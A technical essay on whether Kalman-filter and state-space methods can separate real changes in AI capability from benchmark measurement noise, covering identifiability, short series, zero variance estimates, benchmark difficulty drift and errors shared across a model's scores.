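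The test assumes a linear system in a steady state, so it also requires the analyst to remove the trend first. It covers only nearby parameter values, so it can miss a second solution far from the first. A rank calculated for a general φ also does not hold for every value; at φ = 0, the rank in the first row falls from 3 to 2.

### Rank conditions in control theory

Control engineers often know from physics how a hidden state moves and need to estimate only the noise covariances. Raman Mehra argued in 1970 that these are identifiable if the system is observable and controllable, which roughly means that the readings eventually reveal every part of the state and that shocks reach every part. A later counterexample showed that these conditions aren't sufficient. *On the Identification of Noise Covariances and Adaptive Kalman Filtering* (Zhang, Sidoti and colleagues, 2020) gives a necessary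 and sufficient condition.

Their idea is to combine successive prediction errors with weights that make the hidden state cancel. With one state and a known φ, the combination can be as simple as y_t − φy_{t−1}, which equals w_t + v_t − φv_{t−1} and contains only noise. Its variance L₀ and lag-one covariance L₁ are linear in the unknowns:

$$\begin{pmatrix} L_0 \\ L_1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1+\varphi^2 \\ 0 & -\varphi \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} q \\ r \end{pmatrix}$$

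The equations have a unique solution if the columns of the matrix are independent, which they are unless φ is zero. Setting φ to 1 gives the equations for the random walk. The same condition applies to larger systems.

In the counterexample, three hidden states and two sensors give nine unknown variances and covariances, but the matrix has rank eight, which is too low to identify all nine. If the engineer assumes that shocks to different states are independent, six unknowns remain and all are identifiable. Zhang and colleagues also describe two unconnected states with a sensor on only one of them. Shocks to the other state never affect a reading, so nobody can estimate their variance. The same is true of shocks to an ability that no benchmark tests.

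Tracking a drone's position and velocity from position readings alone is the engineering problem most like tracking a moving rate of AI progress. Lee, Ahmed and Russell (2026), in *Hybrid Adaptive Kalman Filtering for Data-Efficient Joint Tracking and Classification*, prove that if shocks to position and velocity may be correlated in any way, their covariances are not identifiable, even when the equations of motion and the measurement noise are known. Many combinations of position shocks and correlations give exactly the same readings, but in their construction the variance of the velocity shocks is the same in every combination. The equivalent for capability is ω², the variance of shocks to the rate of progress, so a correlation between the two kinds of shock would make the estimate of q less certain but leave ω² identifiable.

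To remove the ambiguity, Lee and colleagues assume that all shocks come from random acceleration. The speed at which velocity reverts, the strength of the acceleration and the measurement noise can then all be identified using a ratio of covariances much like γ₂/γ₁. Physics justifies this assumption for a drone, but there is no comparable reason to think that one-off gains in AI and lasting changes in its rate of progress have a single source, or that they are independent. Either assumption is therefore a substantive claim about AI progress.

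All these methods treat the shocks as random draws with a constant variance. Kong, Sukkarieh and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability Analysis of Noise Covariances for LTI Stochastic Systems with Unknown Inputs*, drop that assumption for part of the system and allow outside influences of any size and pattern. They look for combinations of readings in which these influences cancel. They find that process and measurement noise are jointly identifiable only under restrictive conditions, even with enough sensors to reconstruct the whole state apart from noise and the outside influences.

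With a single benchmark, if a new training method could raise or lower capability by any amount at any release, an analyst could attribute every reading entirely to these jumps and set the measurement noise to zero. With two benchmarks of equal slope, the analyst could subtract one score from the other to remove the jumps, but this would also remove capability and leave only information about noise. Separating q from r therefore requires some stable pattern in the jumps.

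### Deviations that do not last

If φ is zero, a model's deviation from the trend implies nothing about the next model's. Every autocovariance after γ₀ is then zero, and

$$\gamma_0 = q + r$$

is the only equation left. If γ₀ is 2, a q of 0.5 with an r of 1.5 fits exactly as well as the reverse. A developer's releases might behave this way if they switched unpredictably between flagships and budget models.

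The usual solution is to fix one of the variances with outside information, for example by testing the same model repeatedly to estimate r. Setting r equal to the run-to-run variance assumes that there is no other measurement error. But repeated runs with the same settings miss differences in test procedure, like the one behind the two results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An analyst who made this assumption would count every other error as real change.

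Persistence also becomes unidentifiable if q is zero. Capability then follows its trend exactly, and there are no deviations whose fading anyone could observe.

### Errors that move with capability

The filter assumes that a model's true surprise and the error in its score are unrelated. They might not be. A new kind of model could be far above the trend while existing test setups fail to bring out its ability, which would make the covariance c between w and v negative. It would be positive if developers tuned the test setup most carefully for their strongest models. The autocovariances become

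$$\gamma_0 = P + r + 2c, \qquad \gamma_1 = \varphi(P + c), \qquad \gamma_2 = \varphi^2(P + c)$$

The ratio γ₂/γ₁ still gives φ, but the other equations determine only P + c and r + c. The autocovariances 2, 0.8 and 0.64 are now compatible with a whole range of answers:

| Covariance c | Process noise q | Measurement noise r |
|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 0.90 | 2.5 |
| −0.5 | 0.54 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0.36 | 1 |
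| 0.375 | 0.225 | 0.625 |

The top and bottom rows are the extremes, because a covariance can't exceed √(qr) in size. Even unlimited data would therefore only narrow q to a fourfold range. In Barraquand and Gibaud's version of the problem, the error in one count is correlated with the shock that affects the next. Their example is bad weather that slows population growth and also makes animals harder to see.

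The filter's estimate for the newest model is the same in every row, because sets of parameters that imply the same distribution of readings also imply the same forecast of the next reading, which is φ times the current estimate. The error bar differs between rows, as do the smoother's estimates for earlier models, which an analyst would use to date an acceleration.

Economists face the same problem when they divide national income into a lasting trend and a temporary cycle. Hartl, Tschernig and Weber (2020), in *Fractional trends and cycles in macroeconomic time series*, discuss a 2003 result by James Morley and colleagues that the model is not identifiable if the trend is a random walk, the trend and cycle shocks are correlated, and the cycle depends only on its own previous value. Suitable differencing leaves only two nonzero autocovariances to determine three unknowns, the variances of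 the two shocks and their covariance. Letting the cycle depend on its last two values adds the third equation needed.

One advantage of the random walk is that q, the amount of lasting change, can be identified even when errors are correlated. With plain measurement noise, the observed changes have variance q + 2r + 2c and lag-one covariance −(r + c). Adding twice the covariance to the variance gives q, whatever c is. Correlated errors do prevent the analyst from learning r and c separately.

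The usual fix is to set c to zero, which is a substantive assumption. Hartl and colleagues note that, in the unidentifiable case, this restriction produces a different trend and cycle from a standard method without it. They also cite evidence of a strong negative correlation in national income and similar series. Their solution lets the trend's memory take values between those of a random walk and smoother or rougher processes, which makes the model identifiable in every case except the exact random walk. It replaces an assumption about correlation with one about how the effects of old shocks build up or fade. They warn that an analyst who assumes a random walk will overestimate the variance of lasting shocks if the true trend has more momentum than that. For capability, the analyst would mistake a changing rate of progress for large one-off gains.

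### Factors without fixed labels

Some identification failures arise only because the hidden factor q has no natural unit. If the benchmark's slope α is unknown, γ₁ becomes α²φP, and the data determine only the product α²P. Setting one benchmark's slope, or loading, to 1 resolves this. For a single factor, this just chooses a unit and is harmless as long as nobody compares raw values of q between studies with different units.

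With two mean-reverting factors, the autocovariance at any gap h of a quarter or more is

$$\gamma_h = \varphi_1^h P_1 + \varphi_2^h P_2$$

Exchanging the labels 1 and 2 leaves the sum unchanged. In Binkowski and colleagues' model of commodity prices, swapping the short-term and long-term factors changes neither the prediction errors nor their covariances, so they require the short-term factor to revert at least as fast as the long-term one. Without such an ordering, a calculation that averages over both solutions could give useless results, such as 0.6 for both persistences when the true values are 0.9 and 0.3. The rank test can't detect this problem because the two solutions are far apart.

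Ordering the factors by persistence is harmless if the labels are only names, but it becomes a substantive assumption when the analyst calls one factor capability and the other error. Suppose a developer's test settings change only every few years, while its technical leads fade within months. The error is then more persistent than capability, and an analyst who assumed the opposite would treat the settings as capability and discard the leads as noise. If the two factors were equally persistent, the sum would reduce to φ^h(P₁ + P₂), and no ordering could recover the separate variances.

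Several factors can also be rotated, with no effect on any score. If θ is a list of abilities and a is the list of a benchmark's loadings on them, then for any rotation M

$$a^\top\theta = (Ma)^\top(M\theta)$$

Suppose that coding and mathematics are independent abilities with equal variances. An analyst could describe the same models with one axis for strength in both and another for strength in coding relative to mathematics. If coding improves by 20 points a year and mathematics by 10, the values on the new axes rise by about 21 and 7. Both descriptions predict the same scores, but the first factor rises at a different rate in each.

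Release dates can help rule out rotated axes. If leads in coding fade faster than leads in mathematics, the rotated axes influence each other from one release to the next, so an analyst can rule them out by requiring each axis to evolve independently. If both leads fade at the same rate, this requirement no longer rules them out.

The usual solution is to fix some loadings at zero, for instance by assuming that a mathematics benchmark doesn't depend on coding ability. For independent factors with a variance of 1, two factors require one such restriction and four require six. Restrictions that only choose an orientation don't affect predicted scores, but any claim that a particular ability has sped up assumes they are correct, because the loadings define that ability. The unstable axes in the four-ability version of the ECI were an example of this freedom to choose an orientation.

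### A trend shared with the tests

The most serious failure for claims about progress concerns the trend itself, which the calculations with a mean-reverting state assumed the analyst could subtract. Ho and colleagues keep each difficulty fixed, so an analyst can shift their scale only by a constant, which doesn't affect the pace of progress. If difficulties can change over time, the analyst can add a whole trend to capability and difficulty alike:

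$$\alpha_b\left[(\theta_t + gt) - (D_{b,t} + gt)\right] = \alpha_b\,(\theta_t - D_{b,t})$$

The scores are the same whether the frontier rises by 14 points a year on unchanging tests or stands still while every test becomes 14 points easier each year. This also holds if any other function of time replaces gt. For example, if tests began getting easier at a faster rate in 2024, the scores would look the same as if capability had accelerated.

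A benchmark's effective difficulty can fall even if its questions stay the same. Questions and answers may leak into training data, developers may train models on similar tasks, and evaluators may adopt better scaffolds. Better scaffolds make AI systems more useful but do not improve the models themselves.

The pace of progress is therefore identifiable only if the difficulty of at least one benchmark stays fixed or changes in a known way. Choosing a benchmark to mark zero, as Ho and colleagues did with WinoGrande, is a harmless convention for setting the scale's level, but holding its difficulty constant over time is a substantive assumption. If true capability rises by 11 points a year and the anchor benchmark becomes 3 points easier each year, the estimated pace will be 14. The ECI's two anchor models can't prevent this error, because fixing their values doesn't keep the tests' difficulty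 constant.

Comparing benchmarks can reveal only how their difficulty drifts relative to one another. If scores on one test rise as though it were getting 3 points a year easier than the others, the data show that difference, but not whether that test became easier or the others became harder. A drift common to all the tests can't be detected by comparing them.

The same freedom returns if evaluators replace their benchmarks without enough overlap. Suppose no model from before 2024 took any of the later tests, and no later model took the older ones. The analyst could then add any constant to all the later capabilities and difficulties without changing the predicted scores, so the estimated progress between the two periods would be arbitrary, even if each test's difficulty never changed.

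*Unobservable Systems* (Kost, Duník and colleagues, 2025) discusses groups of atomic clocks whose operators can measure only the differences between them. An error common to all the clocks doesn't appear in those differences, so the full state of the system is unobservable. The noise variances can still be identifiable, because the paper's method combines the measurements in a way that cancels the hidden state and then estimates the variances from what remains. The method requires known equations of motion and often some known structure in the noise. Benchmark scores likewise measure only the difference between capability and difficulty, so an analyst could know exactly how noisy the scores are and still not know how fast capability is rising.

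Evaluators can measure part of what they would otherwise have to assume. A released model's weights don't change, so retesting an old model shows whether changes to the test procedure have raised scores. Retesting doesn't show whether the questions were in newer models' training data. To check that, evaluators need to give secret questions to old and new models under the same settings.

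## Whether a short series can separate real change from noise

A developer that releases a flagship model every quarter takes seven and a half years to produce 30 readings. The autocovariances of the series determine the persistence φ, the process noise q and the measurement noise r. With so few readings, an analyst can only estimate these autocovariances, and small errors in the estimates become large errors in φ, q and r.

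In the earlier example, autocovariances of 2, 0.8 and 0.64 gave a φ of 0.8, a q of 0.36 and an r of 1. If the last autocovariance were 0.72 instead, φ would be 0.9, r would be 1.11, and q would fall by more than half, to 0.17. With 30 readings, the standard error of that autocovariance is about 0.63, almost eight times the change from 0.64 to 0.72. Reducing the standard error to 0.08 would take more than 1,800 readings, or over 450 years of quarterly releases.

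Maximum likelihood does better because it uses the covariances at every gap. With 30 readings, the standard large-sample formulas give a standard error of 0.22 for φ and about 50% for r. The estimate of the process noise is much less certain. Being off by one standard error multiplies or divides it by 3.6, so an analyst could easily get 0.10 or 1.3 when the true value is 0.36. These formulas are only rough for such a short series.

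### A ridge in the likelihood

Ecologists found with simulated data that errors in the estimates of q and r tend to offset each other. In the random-walk example, where q was 5 and r was 16, the changes between successive readings had a variance of q + 2r = 37. A q of 15 and an r of 11 give the same variance. The two settings differ only in the correlation between neighbouring changes, which is −0.43 for the first and −0.30 for the second. With 30 changes, the standard error of that correlation is about 0.14, so the analyst can't reliably tell the two settings apart.

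The likelihood forms a long ridge when plotted over q and r. It falls steeply for values that imply the wrong total variance, but hardly changes along the line where more of one noise offsets less of the other.

After many releases, the filter's gain settles at 0.42 with the first pair of variances and at 0.67 with the second. A result 6 points above the filter's prediction therefore raises the capability estimate by 2.5 points with the first pair and by 4.0 with the second.

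Auger-Méthé, Field and colleagues (2015), in *State-space models' dirty little secrets*, plotted this surface for a simulated series and found a diagonal ridge. When they supplied the true hidden states, the ridge became a single clear peak. The difficulty therefore comes from estimating the states and the variances from the same readings. They also cite earlier work in ecology that found the likelihood often has separate peaks, one with no process noise and one with no measurement noise, and that the wrong peak can be higher.

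### Variances estimated as zero

In the random-walk example, a lag-one covariance of −16 gave a q of 37 − 32 = 5. A sample covariance of −19 would instead give 37 − 38 = −1. That difference would not be unusual, because with 30 changes the covariance has a standard error of about 8. A variance can't be negative, so maximum likelihood often estimates q as zero in such cases. The software company Estima, in *Stock Watson JASA 1998*, gives the same explanation for zero estimates.

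Econometricians call this the pile-up problem. *Distribution of the ML Estimator of an MA(1)* (Shephard, 1993) describes an experiment with 10,000 simulated series of length 50, each equivalent to the changes in a noisy random walk whose process variance was about 1% of its measurement variance. The estimated process variance was zero or almost zero in 3,278 of them. Later work proved that an estimate of exactly zero has a positive probability, which the experimenters had thought impossible. If the true process variance is zero, that probability approaches 66% as the series gets longer. Very short series can also produce the opposite error, in which the estimated measurement noise is zero and every fluctuation counts as real change.

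*Median Unbiased Estimation of Coefficient Variance in a Time-Varying Parameter Model* (Stock and Watson, 1998) calculates how often different methods estimate a process variance of exactly zero. One version of maximum likelihood estimates the starting level as an extra parameter, and another averages over all possible starting levels. Stock and Watson's own method is median-unbiased, meaning its estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low. The table converts their long-series results to 30 readings, so the first column is approximate.

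| Process noise as a share of measurement noise (standard deviations) | Zero estimates, starting level estimated | Zero estimates, starting level averaged out | Zero estimates, median-unbiased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96% | 66% | 50% |
| 10% | 81% | 47% | 34% |
| 17% | 65% | 35% | 24% |
| 33% | 30% | 13% | 9% |
| 67% | 7% | 2% | 1% |

Shephard and Harvey (1990) had already found, in *On the Probability of Estimating a Deterministic Component*, that the treatment of the starting level makes a large difference. An analyst should check how a software package treats it before interpreting an estimate of zero.

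In the flagship example, the process noise has a standard deviation of 2.2 points, which is 56% of the measurement noise's 4 points, so a zero estimate of q is fairly unlikely. A zero estimate is much more likely for ω², the variance of the rate of progress. If the yearly rate wanders with a variance of 4 per year, the quarterly rate changes by about 0.25 points per quarter, which is only 11% of the typical one-off gain of about 2.2 points. Even with no measurement noise, the better version of maximum likelihood would estimate ω² as zero almost half the time, implying that the rate of progress never changes.

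Stock and Watson found the same problem in real data. They used 195 quarters of US economic growth per person, from 1947 to 1995, to ask whether the underlying growth rate had changed. The version that estimates the starting level put the variance of the underlying rate at zero, which implies steady underlying growth of 1.8% a year. The median-unbiased estimates of the rate's quarterly standard deviation ranged from 0 to 0.13 percentage points. The highest implies that underlying growth slowed by about 0.9 points between the 1950s and the 1990s. That estimate's 90% interval ran from 0 to 0.62, so the data did not settle whether the underlying rate had changed.

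*Econometric issues with Laubach and Williams' estimates of the natural rate* (2020) treats pile-up as a mere nuisance that matters only when an analyst has to tell a very small variance from zero. That distinction makes a negligible difference to a forecast of the next quarter, but small changes accumulate. Stock and Watson calculate that a standard deviation of 0.1 points per quarter adds up to 1.4 points over their period, which is large beside an average growth rate of 1.8%. The distinction therefore matters to anyone who wants to know whether AI progress has sped up.

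### Years matter more than readings

As the earlier ten-year example showed, the speed of mean reversion κ is hard to estimate even without measurement noise. Suppose an analyst knows the trend and observes the true deviation from it n times, at intervals of h years, so that the observations span T = nh years. The estimate of φ then has a variance of about (1 − φ²)/n. Because κ = −ln(φ)/h, a small error in φ produces an error in κ that is 1/(hφ) times as large. The variance of the estimate of κ is therefore

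$$\text{Var}(\hat\kappa) \approx \frac{1-\varphi^2}{n h^2\varphi^2} = \frac{e^{2\kappa h}-1}{hT}$$

As the interval h shrinks, this variance approaches 2κ/T, which doesn't depend on the number of observations. Sampling more often therefore can't reduce the standard error much below √(2κ/T).

| Observations, with κ = 1 per year | Span | Standard error of κ |
|---|---|---|
| 16 quarterly | 4 years | 0.81 |
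| 48 monthly | 4 years | 0.74 |
| 1,460 daily | 4 years | 0.71 |
| 64 quarterly | 16 years | 0.40 |

Going from quarterly to daily observations reduces the standard error by only about an eighth, whereas observing for four times as many years halves it. The analyst learns about reversion by watching deviations appear and fade. If a typical deviation lasts a year, four years contain just a few, and daily observations record the same few in more detail. With a standard error of 0.71, a 90% interval around a κ of 1 runs from below zero to 2.2, so the data are consistent with half of a developer's lead fading within four months and also with the lead never fading.

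The estimate also tends to be too high. Yu (2012), in *Bias in the Estimation of the Mean Reversion Parameter*, derives an approximation for the bias when observations are frequent and the long-run mean is known:

$$\text{bias} \approx \frac{1}{T}\left(2-\frac{1-e^{-2\kappa T}}{\kappa T}\right)$$

For a κ of 1 and four years of data, the bias is 0.44, so the average estimate would be 1.44. That gives leads a half-life of about six months instead of eight. An older approximation sets the bias at 2/T regardless of κ. Yu tested it on 10,000 simulated series, each with 756 daily observations over three years. The approximation gave a bias of about 0.67 even for very slow reversion, but the actual bias shrank to zero as κ did. *On Finite Time Span Estimators of Parameters for Ornstein-Uhlenbeck Processes* (Han and Kordzakhia, 2025) also warns against such first-order approximations when the span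 is moderate or reversion is slow. An analyst can correct for the average bias, but the spread between estimates remains.

More frequent observations help estimate the size of the shocks. In a simulation from *Mean Reverting Portfolios via Penalized OU-Likelihood Estimation* (2018), observing a process ten times as often over the same span greatly improved the estimate of the shock variance σ² but left the error in the estimated reversion speed unchanged.

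The long-run level is uncertain too. Han and Kordzakhia show that its standard error after T years is σ/(κ√T), even if κ and σ are known. With a σ² of 20 squared index points per year and a κ of 1, the standard error after four years is 2.2 points. A developer that seems 2 points ahead of its long-run level might therefore not be ahead.

Measurement noise makes all of this worse. In the example with autocovariances of 2, 0.8 and 0.64, 30 noise-free readings would give φ a standard error of 0.11, and the noise doubles it to 0.22.

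### When noise exceeds real change

To see how often estimation goes wrong, Auger-Méthé and colleagues simulated the bathroom-scale model with one reading per date. They set φ to 0.7 and the standard deviation of the measurement noise to 0.1. They varied the standard deviation of the process noise over seven values from 0.01 to 1, so the measurement noise ranged from ten times the process noise to a tenth of it. For each value they generated 200 series of 100 readings, 1,400 series in all. They gave the fitting program the initial state, which should have made estimation easier, but not φ or either variance.

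Auger-Méthé and colleagues then compared estimates of the hidden states made with the fitted parameters to estimates made with the true parameters. In 29.6% of the series, the typical error was at least 50% larger with the fitted parameters than with the true ones. They report that the problems were much more frequent when measurement noise was large compared with process noise, but do not give separate failure rates for each noise level.

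This is because measurement noise weakens the correlation between neighbouring readings. When the measurement noise has ten times the standard deviation of the process noise, the true correlation is only 0.013, whereas chance alone typically produces a correlation of about 0.1 in either direction in a series of 100 unrelated readings. The true correlation rises to 0.23 at a ratio of two and to 0.46 at equal noise levels, which is much easier to detect.

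Many of the noisiest series therefore produced estimates of φ near zero. At zero, the two variances can't be separated even in principle, and the program often attributed all the variation to process noise. The estimated states then followed the readings almost exactly, so the filter removed hardly any noise from the series that had the most. If this happened with benchmark scores, the analyst would report every lucky or unlucky result as a real change in capability.

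Series of 500 readings gave better results when the measurement noise was at most twice the process noise, but many estimates still failed at ratios of five and ten. A φ of 0.99 or a random walk also reduced the problem but did not remove it at the highest ratio. A second maximum likelihood program gave nearly identical results. A Bayesian program with vague priors produced no estimates of zero and usually showed a single smooth peak, but that peak was often in the wrong place, which made the problem harder to notice.

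Auger-Méthé and colleagues encountered such errors in real data when they tried to separate polar bears' own movement from the drift of the sea ice beneath them, using about a year of daily positions for each of 15 bears. For three bears, the program estimated almost no error in the ice measurements, although nothing suggested that these bears lived on different ice. The same three had some of the highest estimates of voluntary movement, and so of energy use, probably because the program counted errors in the ice data as walking.

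In the flagship example, the measurement noise is 1.8 times the process noise. Epoch AI's published intervals for several frontier models would put this ratio between 0.4 and 0.7, where estimation is easier. But if those intervals omit errors shared by all of a model's scores, the true ratio is higher. The real series also has only a few dozen releases, far fewer than the 100 readings in these simulations.

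### Easy noise and hard dynamics

Binkowski and colleagues tested a case with many readings per date. Their hidden quantity is the logarithm of a commodity's price, which is the sum of two mean-reverting factors with correlated shocks. The readings are the prices of contracts for delivery at various future dates, which respond differently to the two factors. They simulated these contract prices from known parameters and tried to recover the parameters with a Kalman filter.

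The usual software was sensitive to the starting values of its search. The researchers therefore set a range for each parameter, computed the likelihood for a grid of parameter combinations, and started the search from the one with the highest likelihood. They also applied their ordering constraint, which stops the two factors from exchanging labels. With 8,000 dates, the calculation took ten hours on a 36-processor cloud machine.

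| Dates | Faster reversion speed | Slower reversion speed | Volatility of faster factor | Volatility of slower factor | Correlation of shocks | Measurement noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.28 | 0.035 | 1.39 | 0.18 | −0.95 | 0.0301 |
| 1,000 | 1.50 | 0.99 | 1.20 | 0.54 | −0.36 | 0.0299 |
| 2,000 | 1.53 | 0.98 | 1.26 | 0.44 | −0.36 | 0.0297 |
| 4,000 | 1.49 | 1.01 | 1.34 | 0.47 | −0.59 | 0.0300 |
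| 6,000 | 1.47 | 0.99 | 1.35 | 0.43 | −0.64 | 0.0300 |
| 8,000 | 1.49 | 1.00 | 1.32 | 0.39 | −0.61 | 0.0300 |
| True value | 1.50 | 1.00 | 1.30 | 0.30 | −0.70 | 0.0300 |

With 500 dates, the slower reversion speed was estimated at 0.035, when the true value was 1.00. At the estimated speed, a deviation would take about 20 years to shrink by half, when it really takes about eight months. The estimate of the measurement noise from the same data was almost perfect.

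Binkowski and colleagues do not report the time step, the span or the number of contracts. Their likelihood values are about what 13 contracts with daily prices would produce. If so, 500 trading days cover about two years. Measurement noise is then easy to estimate because it shows up as disagreement between contracts on the same day. Two factors explain 13 prices, which leaves 11 independent pieces of information about the noise each day and 5,500 over the whole series. The noise estimate therefore has a standard error of about 1%. The factors, however, move only once a day, and the two years contain few complete episodes of reversion. Even with perfect observation of the slower factor, the span formula would give its reversion speed a standard error of 1.0.

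The estimates from 1,000 dates onwards look much more accurate than that formula implies. With daily prices, 1,000 dates would cover four years and imply a standard error of 0.71, yet the estimate was 0.99. This is because the reversion speeds also appear in the measurement equation. A deviation that fades quickly has little effect on the price of a contract for delivery in a year, so the prices of different contracts on a single day contain information about κ. Benchmark scores on a single date don't contain this information, because the slope of a mathematics test does not depend on how quickly a developer's lead fades. κ is therefore harder to estimate from a series of AI releases than from the prices in this simulation.

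The process noise estimates needed a much longer series to become accurate than the measurement noise estimates did. With 8,000 dates, the estimated volatility of the slower factor was still 31% too high, so its shock variance was 72% too high. Volatility can be hard to estimate here because the two factors revert at similar speeds and so affect prices in similar ways, which means an error in one can offset an error in the other. Binkowski and colleagues conclude that their estimates are consistent, meaning they converge to the true values as the series grows. The table fits that conclusion, but it has only one set of estimates for each length, so it doesn't show how much the estimates vary between samples.

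Good predictions do not show that a model's parameters are right. In *On Modelling of Crude Oil Futures in a Bivariate State-Space Framework*, He, Binkowski and colleagues (2021) fitted a similar model to 13 monthly oil contracts over three separate four-year periods, then predicted the prices of contracts with later delivery dates. The errors were about 0.5% for the nearest contract and 2% for the furthest, even in the period that included the 2008 crash. But different combinations of parameters can fit prices about equally well, so small errors are weak evidence for any one combination.

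### What outside information can add

When Auger-Méthé and colleagues fixed the measurement noise at its true value, the share of series with badly degraded state estimates fell from 29.6% to 5.0%. The parameter estimates also improved, but some were still at the edge of the permitted range, and some confidence intervals covered every possible value.

The formulas that gave the factor of 3.6 also show how much an analyst would gain in the example with φ = 0.8, q = 0.36 and r = 1. Moving one standard error up or down multiplies or divides the estimate of q by the factor in the table.

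| What the analyst already knows | 30 releases | 100 releases |
|---|---|---|
| Neither r nor φ | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| r | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| r and φ | 1.9 | 1.4 |

Even with r and φ known exactly, 30 releases leave q uncertain by almost a factor of two, so reducing that uncertainty further requires a longer series. Knowing r to within about 20% is nearly as good as knowing it exactly, and leaves q uncertain by a factor of 2.6 after 30 releases.

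An informative prior on r is therefore better than a fixed value, because it can reflect the evidence from repeated tests while allowing for errors those tests don't capture. But the likelihood is nearly constant along the top of a ridge, so the result there depends mostly on the prior. An analyst should repeat the calculation with several reasonable priors and compare each with its posterior to see how much information the scores added.

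Fixing r at the wrong value can be worse than estimating it. Suppose an analyst takes the measurement noise from a published interval with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which gives an r of 2.25, but errors in the test setup make the true value 16. To match the variance of 37 in the random-walk example, the analyst would have to set q to 32.5 instead of 5. The filter would then treat 94% of each surprise as real change, instead of the 42% it would with the right variances. The analyst could check for this error using the correlation between neighbouring changes, which would be about −0.06 under the assumed variances but is −0.43 under the true ones. A series of 30 changes would often reveal a difference that large.

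A profile likelihood shows how much the data alone can determine. The analyst fixes q at one value, finds the best-fitting values of all the other parameters, records the likelihood, and repeats this for many values of q. A sharp peak means the scores constrain q well. In the problematic simulations, Auger-Méthé and colleagues found profiles with flat stretches, several peaks or jagged edges. A flat profile shows that the analyst should report a range, though it doesn't improve the estimate itself. The range could be the newest model's capability under every value of q that fits nearly as well as the best one.

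If the estimate is zero, the median-unbiased method is a useful check. It is about as efficient as the better version of maximum likelihood when the process variance is small, and it produces fewer zeros, but when the variance is large it can need two or three times as many observations for the same accuracy. Auger-Méthé and colleagues also suggest estimating one measurement variance for all the polar bears instead of one for each. An analyst could likewise use one r for several AI developers, but only if their scores are about equally noisy.

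A simulation can test whether any of these methods is adequate for a particular series. The analyst generates several hundred artificial series with the same release dates and the fitted parameters, estimates the parameters of each, and checks how much the estimates vary. A single artificial series isn't enough, because about 70% of Auger-Méthé and colleagues' simulations gave no sign of serious trouble. Repeating the test with parameters from elsewhere on the ridge is also useful, since the fitted ones may be wrong.

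## Whether more benchmarks per model solve the problem

With one score per release, an analyst can barely tell real change from noise. The best reply to the discouraging results on short series is that most releases have several scores. A frozen model's capability doesn't change between tests, so if its scores disagree after allowing for each benchmark's difficulty and slope, the disagreement is measurement noise, and the analyst can estimate it without waiting for another release.

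### Three benchmarks and no time series

Suppose many models have taken the same three benchmarks, and an analyst has rescaled θ and the scores on each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Each score is then

$$x_b = \lambda_b\,\theta + e_b$$

The loading λ is the correlation between the score and capability. If the error e is independent of θ, the score's variance of 1 consists of λ², which comes from capability, and 1 − λ², which is noise. If the errors on different benchmarks are also independent of each other, two benchmarks have only θ in common, and their correlation is the product of their loadings:

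$$r_{12} = \lambda_1\lambda_2 = 0.72, \qquad r_{13} = \lambda_1\lambda_3 = 0.63, \qquad r_{23} = \lambda_2\lambda_3 = 0.56$$

Multiplying the two correlations that involve benchmark 1 and dividing by the remaining one cancels the other loadings:

$$\lambda_1^2 = \frac{r_{12}\,r_{13}}{r_{23}} = \frac{0.72 \times 0.63}{0.56} = 0.81$$

The same calculation gives 0.64 for benchmark 2 and 0.49 for benchmark 3. The loadings are therefore 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and the noise shares are 0.19, 0.36 and 0.51. The calculation uses no release dates.

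Two benchmarks are not enough, because loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 give the same correlation as loadings of 0.96 and 0.75. Three give as many equations as unknowns, so they can't reveal a wrong assumption. Suppose benchmarks 1 and 2 require the same strict answer format, which raises their correlation from 0.72 to 0.80. The estimated noise shares are then 0.10, 0.29 and 0.56, and the first is almost half below its true value. A fourth benchmark provides a check, because the products r₁₂r₃₄, r₁₃r₂₄ and r₁₄r₂₃ should all be equal.

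Thirty models are too few for this method, because the correlation of 0.56 would have a standard error of about 0.13. If the estimate were 0.45 and the other two correlations stayed the same, λ₁² would be 1.01, which implies a negative noise variance. Public data cover more models. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 264 models and 59 benchmarks for the ECI, though its *Overview* gives 41 benchmarks.

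Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks. If every pair had that correlation, each loading would be 0.85 and noise would make up 27% of each benchmark's variance. For models whose true capabilities have a standard deviation of 12 ECI points, a single benchmark would then have noise of about 7 points. The noise share is larger when models differ less. Among frontier models with a standard deviation of 4 points, the same 7 points of noise would make up 75% of the variance, and the correlation between benchmarks would fall to 0.25.

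Averaging across benchmarks reduces independent noise from 7 points with one benchmark to 2.6 with seven and 1 with 49. In the example with 30 releases, the standard error of the process noise estimate was a factor of 3.6 in either direction. If averaging removed the measurement noise completely, the analyst would observe capability directly, and that factor would fall to 1.3.

A few benchmarks may already contain most of the information that a larger set would provide. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) compiled published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Scores on five benchmarks predicted a model's other published scores with a median error of 3.9 percentage points. By comparison, they cite evidence that changing the software that runs a benchmark can shift a score by more than 5 points.

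### Errors that move every score

The three-benchmark calculation treats everything the scores have in common as capability, including any error that moves all of a model's scores together. Let u be this shared release error, with variance s² in squared ECI points. With K equally informative benchmarks, each with independent noise of variance r₁, the average reading has an error variance of

$$s^2 + \frac{r_1}{K}$$

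More benchmarks shrink only the second term.

In the flagship example, the measurement noise had a standard deviation of 4 points, or a variance of 16. Suppose that 7 of the 16 comes from averaging seven benchmarks with a noise variance of 49 each, and the other 9 from a shared error with a standard deviation of 3. The table shows how far a filter raises its estimate when the score is 6 points above a forecast with a variance of 9.

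| Benchmarks | True standard deviation of the reading | Standard deviation implied by disagreement between scores | Rise in estimate if the filter allows for shared error | Rise if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| 28 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 5.0 |
| 98 | 3.1 | 0.7 | 2.9 | 5.7 |

An analyst who ignores the shared error therefore becomes more overconfident with every added benchmark.

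Such errors are common. According to Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard*, their biggest source in evaluations is the company that serves the model over the internet. Some providers returned empty or cut-off answers or refused requests when busy, and the test counted refused requests as failures. One provider did not receive the setting for how long OpenAI's gpt-oss should reason, so the model performed the same at all three levels. Providers also served a newer model noticeably worse than established ones. A model's scores may therefore be too low just after release, when evaluators most want to test it, and rise as providers fix the bugs.

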